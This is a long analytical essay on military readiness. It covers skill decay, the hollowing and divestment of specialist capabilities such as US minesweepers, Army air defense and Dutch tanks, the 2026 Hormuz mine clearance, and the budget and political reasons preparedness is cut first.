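GAO told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that shortages of trained people still limited readiness. Officials from the B-2 bomber program knew of only two technicians trained for one type of maintenance. In a GAO survey, 63% of the ship executive officers who responded found it moderately to extremely difficult to finish repairs at sea with the crews they had. Both officers and sailors called the Navy's maintenance training inadequate. The Navy's investigation of a 2025 collision between the carrier *Harry S. Truman*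 and a merchant ship cited fatigue as a key factor, so not every accident should be blamed on training. Of the nearly 200 recommendations in the work GAO summarized, the Pentagon still had more than 150 to carry out.

Poor training and poor maintenance make each other worse. A shortage of skilled mechanics leaves fewer aircraft to fly, so pilots get less practice. GAO's June 2026 review of the Air Force's refueling tankers listed inadequate training for maintenance crews among the causes of low readiness, along with shortages of spare parts and hangar space, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). GAO also found that growing delays at Air Force repair depots left fewer aircraft available for training.

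In 2013 pilots stopped flying because the money ran out. In 2025 active-duty units had funding for 886,000 flying hours but flew 10% fewer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Requests 1.1M Flying Hours in 2027*. Air Force leaders blamed shortages of pilots and parts. The service then funded its 2026 flying "at executable levels that fall below the minimum training requirement", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Shutdown Had No Major Impact on Flying Hours, Exercises*.

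Leaving out hours that nobody can fly is defensible in a single year's budget. But the low total could become the basis for the next request, and the gap between the hours pilots fly and the hours they need could become normal. For 2027 the Air Force asked for $7.4 billion for active-duty flying, an increase of 22%. The extra money will buy more practice only if the Air Force also has the pilots and working aircraft to use it.

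### How fast skill fades

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 publications. The studies compared people's performance soon after training with their performance after a period without practice. To put different tests on one scale, the researchers divided the change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. This ratio is called an effect size.

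The loss was close to zero within a day of training. After more than a year without practice, the effect size was about −1.4. On a test where newly trained people average 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, this is a fall to 66. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person would then score below about 92% of the newly trained group. This doesn't mean the person has lost 92% of the skill.

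People lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that required accuracy than on those that required speed. Many of the studies taught volunteers an unfamiliar task in a laboratory, so experienced soldiers may forget more slowly. The figures show that loss grows with time, but those for different intervals came from different studies with different tasks, so a commander couldn't use them to predict how quickly a tank crew would lose skill.

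Military flying provides more direct evidence. *Flying Hours and Aircrew Performance* (Hammon and Horowitz, 1990), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, compared aircrews' flying records with their results in exercises. In mock air combat, aircrews with 10% fewer flying hours were roughly 5% less likely to shoot down an opponent and roughly 9% more likely to be shot down. Both recent flying and career experience mattered, so a pilot who misses a year's practice may still be slightly worse years later. However, the study was not an experiment, and squadrons may give more flying to their better pilots, which would make the hours look more valuable than they are.

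### Once a year or once a quarter

Suppose every exercise brings a unit's skill score back to 100, and the unit then loses a tenth of its remaining skill each month. It needs a score of 70 to do its mission.

| | One exercise a year | One exercise a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Score just before the next exercise | 28 | 73 |
| Average score over the year | 57 | 86 |
| Months a year below 70 | About 8½ | 0 |

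Both units would get the same mark in a readiness report that recorded only whether a unit had completed an exercise in the past 12 months. But the quarterly schedule has little margin. If a unit on this schedule misses one exercise, its score falls to 53 before the next, and it spends more than two and a half months below the standard.

Turnover adds to the disadvantage of annual practice. If a third of the members leave each year at a steady rate and untrained newcomers replace them, then just before each exercise almost a third of a unit that practices annually will never have taken part in one. In a unit that practices quarterly, the share is about a twelfth.

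Real units won't follow such a neat curve. The grounded squadrons suggest that one exercise may not fully restore a unit that has gone a year without practice, and some basic skills hardly fade at all. A commander could save money by having small groups practice the fastest-fading skills every quarter and bringing the whole unit together less often. This works less well for a brigade, which also has to practice as a whole.

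### Skill when a machine does the work

People can also lose a skill while working every day if a machine does the part they used to practice. Airline pilots are a well-studied case because the autopilot flies most of each trip.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control had held up fairly well, though they reported rarely practicing either. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the moving map, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. This fits Arthur and colleagues' finding that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. The sample was small, and nobody had tested the same pilots before they came to rely on automation.

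Hand-flying skills can also decay. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two groups also flew different aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a possible loss of skill within months of the arrival of an AI system. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious growths during bowel examinations but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations in the three months before and after the AI arrived, counting how many patients had at least one adenoma, a growth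 that can become cancerous.

Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the patients' health or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found before it was introduced, which is one reason to suspect such a change. Three months is also a short time for someone who has done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much ability. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which they might correct quickly once they noticed, but the study did not test whether they recovered.

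These pilots and doctors still did some of the work by hand. A human fallback unit would get even less practice if an automated force handled every real patrol and arrest, because exercises would be its only chance to do the job. Its members might keep their marksmanship for years and still struggle to work out what was happening and coordinate a response after the machines failed. The unit would most need to rehearse those last two skills, which are expensive to practice because they require many people and a realistic emergency.

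## Specialist capabilities given up between wars

An army that can't afford to train its tank crews can hollow out the battalion by keeping it and letting the crews get worse, or it can disband the battalion and sell the tanks. Officials call the second option divestment, and it removes the unit along with its equipment, school and people.

Divestment is much easier to notice than hollowing, because it happens on a specific date and a minister usually has to defend it. But a hollow unit is usually easier to restore, because it still has a headquarters, a manual, a budget line and suppliers who expect orders. The squadrons that the US Air Force grounded in 2013 needed about nine months to recover, while the divested capabilities described below took years.

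That advantage is lost if a unit stays hollow until its last experienced instructor retires. Rebuilding it is then about as hard as starting again, and in the meantime war planners have been counting on it. A military can also combine the two problems by disbanding a working unit and relying on a replacement that doesn't work yet, as the US Navy arguably did with its minesweepers.

### Minesweepers from Wonsan to Kuwait

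Some naval mines float on a tether and explode when a ship touches them. Others lie on the seabed and react to a passing ship's noise or magnetic field. *Sweeping* means cutting the tethers, or towing a device that imitates a ship so that the mines explode harmlessly. *Hunting* means searching with sonar and destroying the mines one at a time. Traditional minesweepers have wooden hulls to avoid setting off magnetic mines, and this makes the ships of little use for anything else.

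The US Navy ended the Second World War with hundreds of minesweepers and soon scrapped, sold or laid up most of them. By the autumn of 1950 it had about ten in the waters around Japan and Korea. That October it planned to land troops at Wonsan, on the east coast of North Korea, which had laid some 3,000 mines there with Soviet help. Sweeping began on 10 October, and two days later the minesweepers *Pirate* and *Pledge* hit mines and sank. The landing, planned for 20 October, was delayed by nearly a week while the troops sailed up and down the coast. South Korean soldiers had already taken the city by land, so the wait did little harm, but it would have been much more serious if the troops had been needed ashore.

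To speed up the work, the Navy hired Japanese minesweepers, whose crews had been clearing wartime mines from their own harbors since 1945. It also recalled reservists and reactivated old ships. During the 1950s it built dozens of new minesweepers, but then let that fleet age. In July 1987 the tanker *Bridgeton* hit an Iranian mine while under American escort in the Persian Gulf. The escorting warships had no minesweepers with them, so they followed behind the tanker for protection.

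In April 1988 the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine of a type dating to the First World War. The explosion tore a 15-foot-wide hole in the hull and injured ten sailors, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Mine Gap* (2026). On 18 February 1991, during the Gulf War, mines damaged the assault ship *Tripoli* and the cruiser *Princeton* within hours of each other. The *Tripoli* was carrying the Navy's mine-clearing helicopters. Mines were one reason American commanders never carried out a landing on the Kuwaiti coast.

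Hilotin's *Hormuz mine war?* reports that Scott Truver, a mine warfare specialist, counted 20 US warships sunk or badly damaged by enemies since September 1945, 15 of them by mines. Supporters of mine clearance often quote this figure, but most of the 15 ships hit mines during the Korean War. An admiral could easily have spent a whole career without seeing a mine sink or badly damage a US warship. Truver told NPR that mine warfare, including minelaying, gets less than 1% of the Navy's budget, according to KIOS's *Is the U.S. Navy ready to clear sea mines* (2026).

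### Four old ships leave Bahrain

The Navy began building its 14 Avenger-class minesweepers in the 1980s and added 12 smaller Osprey-class minehunters in the 1990s. It had retired all the Ospreys by 2007, after less than 15 years of service, because it expected a new kind of vessel to replace them.

That vessel was the Littoral Combat Ship, a fast aluminum warship meant to carry interchangeable sets of equipment. The mine-clearing set includes a helicopter with a laser detector and a device for destroying mines, and unmanned boats that tow sonar or sweeping gear. The ship sends these into the minefield and stays outside, so its crew is safer than the crews of the *Pirate* and the *Pledge*, which both sank.

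The equipment took much longer than the Navy had planned. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, noted in its fiscal 2015 report that the Navy had not yet demonstrated an effective mine-clearing capability for the ship. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the Navy had improperly declared three of the set's systems ready for use, according to Defense Daily's *DoD IG*. The Navy declared the whole set operational in fiscal 2023.

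In June 2025 the secretary of the Navy certified that the new ships, together with the Navy's diving and bomb disposal teams, could replace the minesweepers and heavy mine-hunting helicopters in the Middle East. The Navy then decommissioned the four Avengers based in Bahrain, each more than 30 years old, and in January 2026 a cargo ship carried them away for disposal. The Navy's four remaining Avengers were all in Japan.

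DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, covering fiscal year 2025, shows how little the Navy knew about the replacement. The Navy ran no operational tests of the mine-clearing set that year. It had put the helicopter systems into service in 2016 without the usual testing, and the data it collected afterward were too limited for the testers to judge whether the complete set worked. The testers did conclude that the unmanned sweeping system was "not operationally suitable". In a 2022 test, that system was available for use only 29% of the time, according to Military Times' *The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026).

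*Demining Hormuz*, by Spendley and Johnston, describes similar complaints in a 2025 briefing by the officer who led the Navy's technical work on mine clearance. Each unmanned boat needed more than four hours of maintenance before a mission and another hour and a half of calibration once in the water. On several missions the sonar recorded nothing, and the crew discovered this only afterward. If the crane or the lift broke, the work stopped, because the ship carried no spare. Crews also had other missions to train for. The article comes from an outlet linked to an investment fund, which said it held no related positions. The article's account agrees with the official testers' findings.

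Some officers defend the new system. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, called it "a very, very good package" when it is "full up", according to Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is ‘a very good package’* (2026). A retired captain who had commanded one of the Bahrain minesweepers told Military Times that people had doubted his ship too, until it proved itself. Both could be right about what the equipment can do when it works, but the sweeping system was available only 29% of the time.

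The new force was hollow in 2025 by the definition used for army brigades. It had ships, crews and an official certificate, but lacked equipment reliable enough to sweep mines for days on end. A count of hulls would have shown only that three modern ships had replaced four minesweepers.

### What mines did in the war with Iran

By the second week of March 2026 there were reports that Iran was mining the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed. Estimates of Iran's stock ran as high as 6,000 mines. On 13 March Defense Secretary Hegseth said there was "no clear evidence" of mines in the strait.

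The three replacement ships had left Bahrain before the war. In mid-March one was in the Indian Ocean and the other two were in Malaysia, according to Military Times' *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *Flurry Of Navy Minesweepers Appear To Be Heading Toward The Middle East*, thought it prudent to move them out of the Gulf but found no clear reason for sending them so far.

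European navies have more dedicated ships for this work, with over two dozen in Poland's navy alone, so the United States had some reason to leave the specialty to its allies. But when President Trump asked them to help secure the strait, they largely declined.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced on 11 April, shortly after a ceasefire, that it had started clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz. On 27 August, four and a half months later, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that American forces had cleared the established shipping lanes. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that he credited Navy divers, SEALs and air power. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) points out that he didn't say how many mines his forces had removed. A few days before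 Cooper's statement, President Trump had made the larger claim that all the mines in the strait's international waters were gone. An international monitoring center still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes.

The mines in the Strait of Hormuz may not have hit anything. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation from September. The International Maritime Organization had estimated in June that the main lanes contained about 80 mines. Maritime authorities had not confirmed any mine strikes, and the only confirmed sighting was by a Pakistani survey ship in May. Iran has since claimed that several tankers hit mines, but no official authority had confirmed this as of about 1 December, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying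 Drone*.

Ships stayed away anyway, and war-risk insurance for a typical supertanker rose to as much as ten times its prewar price, potentially about $10 million. *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force*, by Vianello and Giorguli, two retired members of the Italian navy, argues that the mere suspicion of mines can close a strait to commerce while leaving it passable for warships. A mine-clearing force therefore has to convince insurers that the water is safe, which takes longer than destroying the mines it finds. Even 80 mines can require months of searching, because the searchers don't know when they have found the last one.

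Central Command reported about 1,500 protected crossings by late August and more than 4,000 by the end of November. If it counted both totals the same way, crossings between those dates averaged about 26 a day, compared with 138 a day in 2025. Mines explain only part of the difference. Missiles and other projectiles were hitting tankers, Iran was demanding permits, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. Iran could also replace the mines. In August American forces struck launchers on an Iranian island that were loaded with rockets carrying sea mines, and on 29 November they destroyed a drone boat that was trying to lay more, according to Shafaq News' *CENTCOM* (2026).

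### Would the old minesweepers have helped?

The clearance relied on unmanned boats and underwater vehicles to search the seabed with sonar. Small teams of divers then approached suspected mines in inflatable boats, mostly at night, and attached explosives. Underwater robots could also destroy some mines. The United States reported no casualties. Unmanned search was therefore at least useful, but none of the published accounts shows how much of it the Littoral Combat Ships did. The divers belonged to the older part of the force that the Navy had certified, and they had stayed in practice by disposing of bombs in peacetime.

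Two of the Avengers based in Japan sailed west in April. One of them, the *Chief*, was exercising off northern Japan in July while the clearance was still under way, according to the U.S. 7th Fleet's *U.S. Navy, Japan Maritime Self-Defense Force complete Mine Warfare Exercise 2JA* (2026). If the *Chief* took part in the clearance at all, it left before the work was finished.

Keeping the four Bahrain minesweepers would probably not have reopened the strait in March. They are slow and have to work in or near the minefield, within range of Iranian missiles. The Navy had moved even its newer, faster ships out of range. After the ceasefire, the old ships might have saved weeks, since they and their predecessors had helped clear more than 1,000 mines off Kuwait after the 1991 war. In April, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said wargames suggested that unmanned systems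 could clear the strait in weeks if nobody interfered (Dee, 2026, *Unmanned MCM systems could help clear mines in the Strait of Hormuz*). Clearing it took months, but fighting resumed at intervals from July, so this wasn't a fair test of his forecast.

The Navy doesn't seem satisfied with the mine countermeasures it had. In May the Pentagon opened a contest for technology to find mines on the seabed and destroy mines at various depths, which the new Littoral Combat Ships were already supposed to do. It chose three winners from 80 applicants, as Ceder (2026) reports in *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology*. The contest moved from an open call to tests on the water in less than four months, but the Littoral Combat Ship has taken more than a decade to get from a successful test to a system that sailors can repair at sea.

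### The Army's missing air defense

Short-range air defense protects troops near the front from helicopters, low-flying aircraft and drones. During the Cold War, every American division had its own battalion for this. By the early 2000s these battalions seemed safe to cut, because by most accounts no enemy aircraft had killed an American soldier on the ground since 1953, and the insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had no aircraft.

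The Army took the short-range air defense battalions out of its active divisions and used many of the positions for units that those wars needed, such as military police. The saving is hard to estimate because the Army kept most of the positions and changed what the soldiers did. By 2017 it had nine of these battalions left, seven of them in the National Guard.

The war in eastern Ukraine led the US Army to reconsider its cuts to short-range air defense in 2014, when Russia began using drones to find Ukrainian units for its artillery to destroy. As a quick first step, the Army took old truck-mounted launchers for the Stinger, a small anti-aircraft missile, out of storage and taught soldiers from other specialties to fire the missile from the shoulder in a course of a few weeks. In November 2018 it activated a short-range air defense battalion in Germany, which received its first new vehicles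 in 2021, about 16 years after the cuts.

The new vehicle took three years, which is fast for the Army. The Army saved time by mounting existing missiles and an existing gun on the Stryker, an armored vehicle it already owned. In 2020 it signed a contract worth up to $1.2 billion to build the vehicles.

The Stinger missile was harder to bring back. When Ukraine needed Stingers in 2022, the manufacturer, Raytheon, said the Pentagon hadn't bought any for about 18 years. Small foreign orders had kept some production going, but some of the electronic parts were no longer made, so engineers had to redesign part of the missile's seeker. The company brought back retired employees in their seventies to show new workers how to build it. The Army placed a $624 million order in May 2022 and expected to wait about four years for the missiles. Much of that order replaced Stingers given to Ukraine, so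 the full amount shouldn't be counted as a cost of the earlier cuts.

In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The Cold War air defense battalions that the Army had cut were also meant for a somewhat different threat. They had trained to shoot down helicopters and jets, and would have needed new sensors and tactics to deal with cheap drones. If the Army had kept them all, it would still have had a good deal of rebuilding to do, though with experienced people to do it.

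### The Dutch tanks

In April 2011 the Dutch defense minister, Hans Hillen, announced cuts of about €1 billion a year. The cuts included the army's last two tank battalions, which had about 60 Leopard 2 tanks. The Netherlands had owned tanks since the Second World War but had spent the previous decade fighting in places like Afghanistan without them. In 2014 it agreed to sell 100 Leopards, including some already in storage, to Finland for about €200 million.

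Russia seized Crimea a few weeks later. In 2016, about 100 Dutch soldiers joined a German tank battalion, using 18 tanks that the Netherlands leased from Germany instead of buying back its own. This one company can't replace two battalions, but it costs far less and keeps a supply of people who know how to command and repair tanks and train others on them. Britain did something similar for the crews of its patrol aircraft.

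In 2024 the Dutch government decided to form a full tank battalion again, and in 2025 it ordered 46 new Leopards for more than €1 billion. That is over €20 million a tank, compared with about €2 million for each tank it sold to Finland. The comparison exaggerates the loss, since the new price includes support and a more modern tank, while the old tanks would have needed expensive upgrades. The Netherlands also saved the cost of running two battalions for well over a decade, and it is unclear whether it came out ahead financially. The new battalion is due to be ready around 2030. By then the country will have gone about 19 years without a tank battalion of its own, and so far it has been lucky not to need one.

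### The slowest part to rebuild

A military regenerating a unit needs instructors, doctrine, equipment, and a supplier to keep the equipment working. It can rebuild several of these at once, so the total time depends mostly on whichever takes longest.

| | Instructors and crews | Doctrine | Equipment | Supplier | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mine clearance | Divers and some minesweeper crews remained | Old methods available; methods for unmanned boats still developing | In development for over a decade | Existing, but sailors often need its experts for repairs | Reliable unmanned equipment |
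| US short-range air defense | Guard units and the Army's air defense school remained | Needed revising for drones | About three years, from existing parts | Missile production had nearly stopped | The missile |
| Dutch tanks | Kept alive in a German battalion since 2016 | Shared with Germany | About five years from order to full battalion | Still building Leopards for other countries | The tanks |

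Equipment or its supply took the longest to restore in all three cases, partly because someone had kept trained people. If the Dutch had not sent soldiers to Germany, they would have had to find instructors abroad before they could use a new tank. At Wonsan in 1950, Japanese crews made up for the US Navy's shortage of trained people. A country can borrow skills from an ally much faster than it can develop them, if the ally has kept those skills and is willing to help.

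Dutch tanks were also easier to restore because Germany, Norway and others were still buying Leopards, while hardly anyone was buying Stingers. Before giving up equipment, a government can check whether other countries are still buying it. This is a better guide to the cost of reversing the decision than the equipment's sale price.

### Capabilities that nobody missed

These cases are seriously biased toward capabilities that were needed again, because people write about a lost capability when they find they need it in a war. Capabilities that armies dropped and never wanted again are hard to find in the literature.

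For a century and a half, the US Army protected American harbors from enemy fleets with heavy guns in coastal forts. It scrapped the guns after the Second World War and abolished the Coast Artillery Corps as a separate branch in 1950. Aircraft and submarines could do the job better, and no enemy fleet has attacked an American harbor since. Had the Army kept the guns manned, their crews would no doubt have complained of neglect, even though the guns were no longer the best defense. The US Navy likewise retired its patrol airships in the early 1960s.

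Suppose a military drops 20 specialties that would each have cost $50 million a year to keep, and over the next 20 years it needs three of them. Keeping all 20 would have cost $20 billion. If being without each of the three costs $5 billion, including rebuilding it, dropping all 20 was cheaper by $5 billion. If each costs $10 billion, the military should have kept them all. There are three failures in both cases, so a historian can't tell from the number of failures whether the policy was wrong.

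Following every item in one round of cuts would be fairer. The Dutch cuts of 2011 would be a good place to start, since they covered minehunters, fighter aircraft and transport helicopters as well as the tanks, which are what most people remember.

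## Why capacity without visible peacetime use is cut first

A whole round of cuts also shows more clearly how officials choose what to give up. Suppose a small navy has to save a total of 100 this year from five accounts: patrols already at sea, a new frigate that is half built, missiles to be stored for a war, a two-week exercise for the whole fleet, and a second command post that would take over if an enemy destroyed the main one.

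| Account | Planned commitments this year | Cash saved this year by cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 200 | 180 |
| New frigate | 200 | 10 |
| Missiles for the war reserve | 100 | 20 |
| Fleet exercise | 60 | 55 |
| Second command post | 30 | 25 |

People usually claim that the missiles, the exercise and the command post lose funding because the public sees little benefit from them in peacetime. There are five separate arguments for this claim. People often conflate them, but they point to different accounts, and all have weaknesses.

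### A cut has to save money this year

A legislature usually gives a military permission to sign contracts, and the military then pays contractors over several years as they do the work. Cancelling the frigate therefore saves only 10 this year, and the navy may owe the shipyard compensation. Cancelling the exercise saves nearly its whole cost at once, because the fuel and transport bills would all have been due within a few weeks. Cancelling a missile order, like cancelling the frigate, frees little cash in the first year, because missiles take two to four years from contract to delivery, according to CSIS.

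This argument is strongest when a cut comes unexpectedly mid-year, as in the United States in 2013, when squadrons stopped flying but every weapon program continued.

However, the argument depends on whether the legislature limits cash spending or new commitments. If the navy has to cut 100 from its new commitments, cancelling the missile order is enough and the exercise can go ahead. The caps that Congress set in 2011 were of this kind, since they limited new permission to spend.

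Weapons have also been easier to cut than the argument suggests. The Congressional Research Service found that from the 1950s through the 1990s, procurement fell more steeply than the overall defense budget whenever that budget shrank. The need for quick savings cannot explain why the patrols continue, because stopping them would save more cash this year than cancelling everything else on the list.

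### Superiors reward what they can measure

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), called the peacetime army a "procedural" organization, meaning that its managers can see what people do but not the results. Wei's *Difference between peacetime and wartime* recounts Wilson's point that in the chaos of war, commanders lose track of what their people are doing but find out how well the army fights.

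Officers who do well in peacetime may be wrong for war. The historian Michael Howard noted that many senior commanders fail at the start of a war because they have been absorbed in peacetime administration, according to Air University (1983). Some officers do adapt. George Patton complained in 1913 about the hectic pace of his duties in Kansas, and five years later he was leading an attack in France.

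Even a victory can leave people unsure how ready the force was. Senator John McCain argued in 1993 that American forces had not been ready to fight when they deployed for the Gulf War, despite record readiness funding. In his view, they had time to fix their problems only because Iraq waited for months.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do when it can measure only some of a worker's tasks. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching writing. In another, a factory worker paid by the piece has little reason to take care of the machines.

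Suppose an officer works ten hours a day, divided between preparing for inspections and practicing for war. Superiors can grade only the inspections. The unit needs both, so let its value in war be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, and nine hours on inspections gives 9 × 1 = 9. If promotion depends only on the inspection grade, the officer will spend all ten hours on inspections, and the unit's value in war will be zero. A bigger reward might persuade the officer to work twelve hours, but the value would still be zero because all twelve would go to inspections.

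Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in a case like this the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus. Their proof covers only schemes in which pay changes in proportion to the measured result, and it assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same hours.

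An employer can also restrict the competing tasks, or split the job so that one person does the measurable work and another does the rest. Both remedies have rough equivalents in the Pentagon. In 1994 General Meyer's readiness task force wanted a way to fund operations abroad without taking money from units that stayed at home. In 2026 auditors asked for one office in charge of munitions, which is roughly a split job. But the model leaves out the risk that a separate office can still lose its budget.

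This argument may overstate the problem. Officers draw fixed salaries, so the distortion comes mainly through promotion, and many care about being ready whether or not anyone grades it. In the model in *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011), firms have less need to narrow the jobs of workers who are motivated by moral standards. A dangerous neighbor may also reduce the problem. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that the more exposed a state is, the more competitively its military is likely to behave in peacetime, though this is a plausible generalization rather than a measured result.

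Nobody can observe the frigate's value in a war either, but the navy can report its patrols and port visits every year.

### Voters reward relief and ignore preparation

Elected officials also have to decide whether to pay for benefits that nobody may notice. Natural disasters provide unusually good evidence about this. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. It covers almost all of the 3,141 American counties, leaving out Alaska, which doesn't report results by county. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. It then tests whether the president's party did better in a county after the government had spent more there, allowing for the county's usual voting and national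 swings.

Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The researchers detected no effect of preparedness spending on votes, yet they estimated that $1 of it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

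The $7 estimate is quite uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about $1.60 to $13, though even $1.60 would have been a good return. The estimate is also an average over past projects, so the next project might return less.

The evidence doesn't support several obvious explanations for the voters' behavior. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the work began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about whom to thank is probably not the main reason. They ignored large projects as well as small ones. They also didn't respond much more strongly to relief in the last year before an election than to relief over the previous three years. They did reward relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the study can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid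 directly to them.

This makes the study harder to apply to defense. Everyone shares the benefit of a well-defended country, much as everyone shares a cleared road, so voters might not reward a successful military response either. Building the frigate, by contrast, provides wages to identifiable shipyard workers, so it may win votes even though it is also a form of preparation.

Voters sometimes support prevention after a highly visible disaster. Healy and Malhotra cite airport security after the September 11 attacks and a $4.1 billion flood-control bond that Californians approved after Hurricane Katrina. Such support may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there put flood protection first. These figures exaggerate the fall because the first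 counts people's top two priorities and the second counts only their top one.

Officials may also be able to make preparation more visible. In the late 1990s a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. From 1996 to 2000, the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than in others. This evidence is only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

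### Services and districts protect their own

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, introduced the idea of "organizational essence" in his work on bureaucratic politics in the 1970s. He defined it as the dominant group's view of what the organization's missions and capabilities should be. He argued that a service fights hardest for the money that supports its essence and cares much less about everything else. Air Force officers, for example, cared more about flying combat aircraft than about transporting the Army. If a navy's admirals have made their careers commanding warships, the frigate is fairly safe from cuts, but few of them will defend the second command post. This may partly explain why the US Navy repeatedly let its minesweepers age.

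A simpler reason for politicians to protect factories is that their voters work there. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2011 speech in which General Martin Dempsey said that contractors and lawmakers were worrying about the production lines for the Abrams tank and the Bradley armored vehicle. He wanted Army leaders to think instead about how to reshape the Army.

If an analyst infers a service's "essence" from what it kept, every cut will seem to confirm the theory. A fair test has to identify the essence beforehand, for example from the careers of the service's top officers. On that test, the events of 2013 are hard for the theory to explain, because an Air Force run by pilots grounded more than a quarter of its operational squadrons. An analyst who replies that the Air Force kept the aircraft, and that pilots care most about the size of the fleet, is choosing the essence after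 seeing the result.

Local politics doesn't clearly favor ships over ammunition, because ammunition plants also have workers and representatives in Congress. But a factory can stay open on small orders, so a politician who saves a missile production line may save the jobs without getting the military many missiles.

### A backup looks like waste

In the 1940s, officials in Washington argued over whether to unify the armed services. Lofgren (2017), in *History of Thought in Defense Acquisitions*, recounts a complaint from that debate that an airfield near the capital had two of everything. Robert Lovett, a senior War Department official, expected substantial savings from combining the services' purchasing, inspection and research organizations, and hoped this would leave more money for pure science in peacetime.

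The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with a flight he had taken on which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem and landed safely. Landau wrote that a commercial airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system", and he thought that public organizations could benefit from redundancy too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies his argument to the Pentagon and quotes his warning that nobody could detect errors in an organization with only the minimum number of parts.

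Backups help much less if the same event can disable all of them. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, gives an example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. If a car has two brake circuits that each have a 1-in-10 chance of failing independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100. A third circuit reduces the chance of losing all the brakes to 1 in 1,000. Now suppose all the circuits use the same brake fluid, which has a 1-in-20 chance of being lost. The chance of having no brakes is then about 6% with two circuits and about 5% with three.

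In 1989, fragments from an engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10 airliner, a failure the aviation industry had considered impossible.

If the navy's second command post depends on the main post's power and communications, it could fail along with the main post, and an official who wants to close it may be right. The navy could check for this dependence by switching off the main post for a day. The American roundout brigades were also a partly dependent backup, because they needed thousands of trainers from the active army they were supposed to reinforce. Even when two units are separate, the work may not get done if each assumes the other will do it.

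### Which accounts the navy cuts

| Argument | Most likely to lose | Most likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Savings this year | Patrols, exercise | Frigate |
| Measurable results | Missiles, exercise | Patrols |
| Votes | Missiles, exercise, command post | Frigate, because of the wages it pays |
| Identity and jobs | Command post | Frigate |
| Duplication | Command post | Anything without a duplicate |

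None of these arguments favors cutting the frigate, and only the need for quick cash favors cutting the patrols. The navy cancels the exercise, the command post and the missile order, which save 55, 25 and 20. These cuts save 100 this year but remove 190 of planned activity, and none of them is visible from shore.

If the navy had to cut new commitments instead, cancelling the missile order would provide the whole 100, so the crews would hold their exercise and the command post would stay open. The same political pressures can therefore leave a navy short of practice or short of missiles, depending partly on how the legislature counts savings.

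The navy may also be right to cancel the missiles. If the neighbor it feared has just scrapped its fleet, a smaller stock is probably a sensible way to save money.

### How well the record fits

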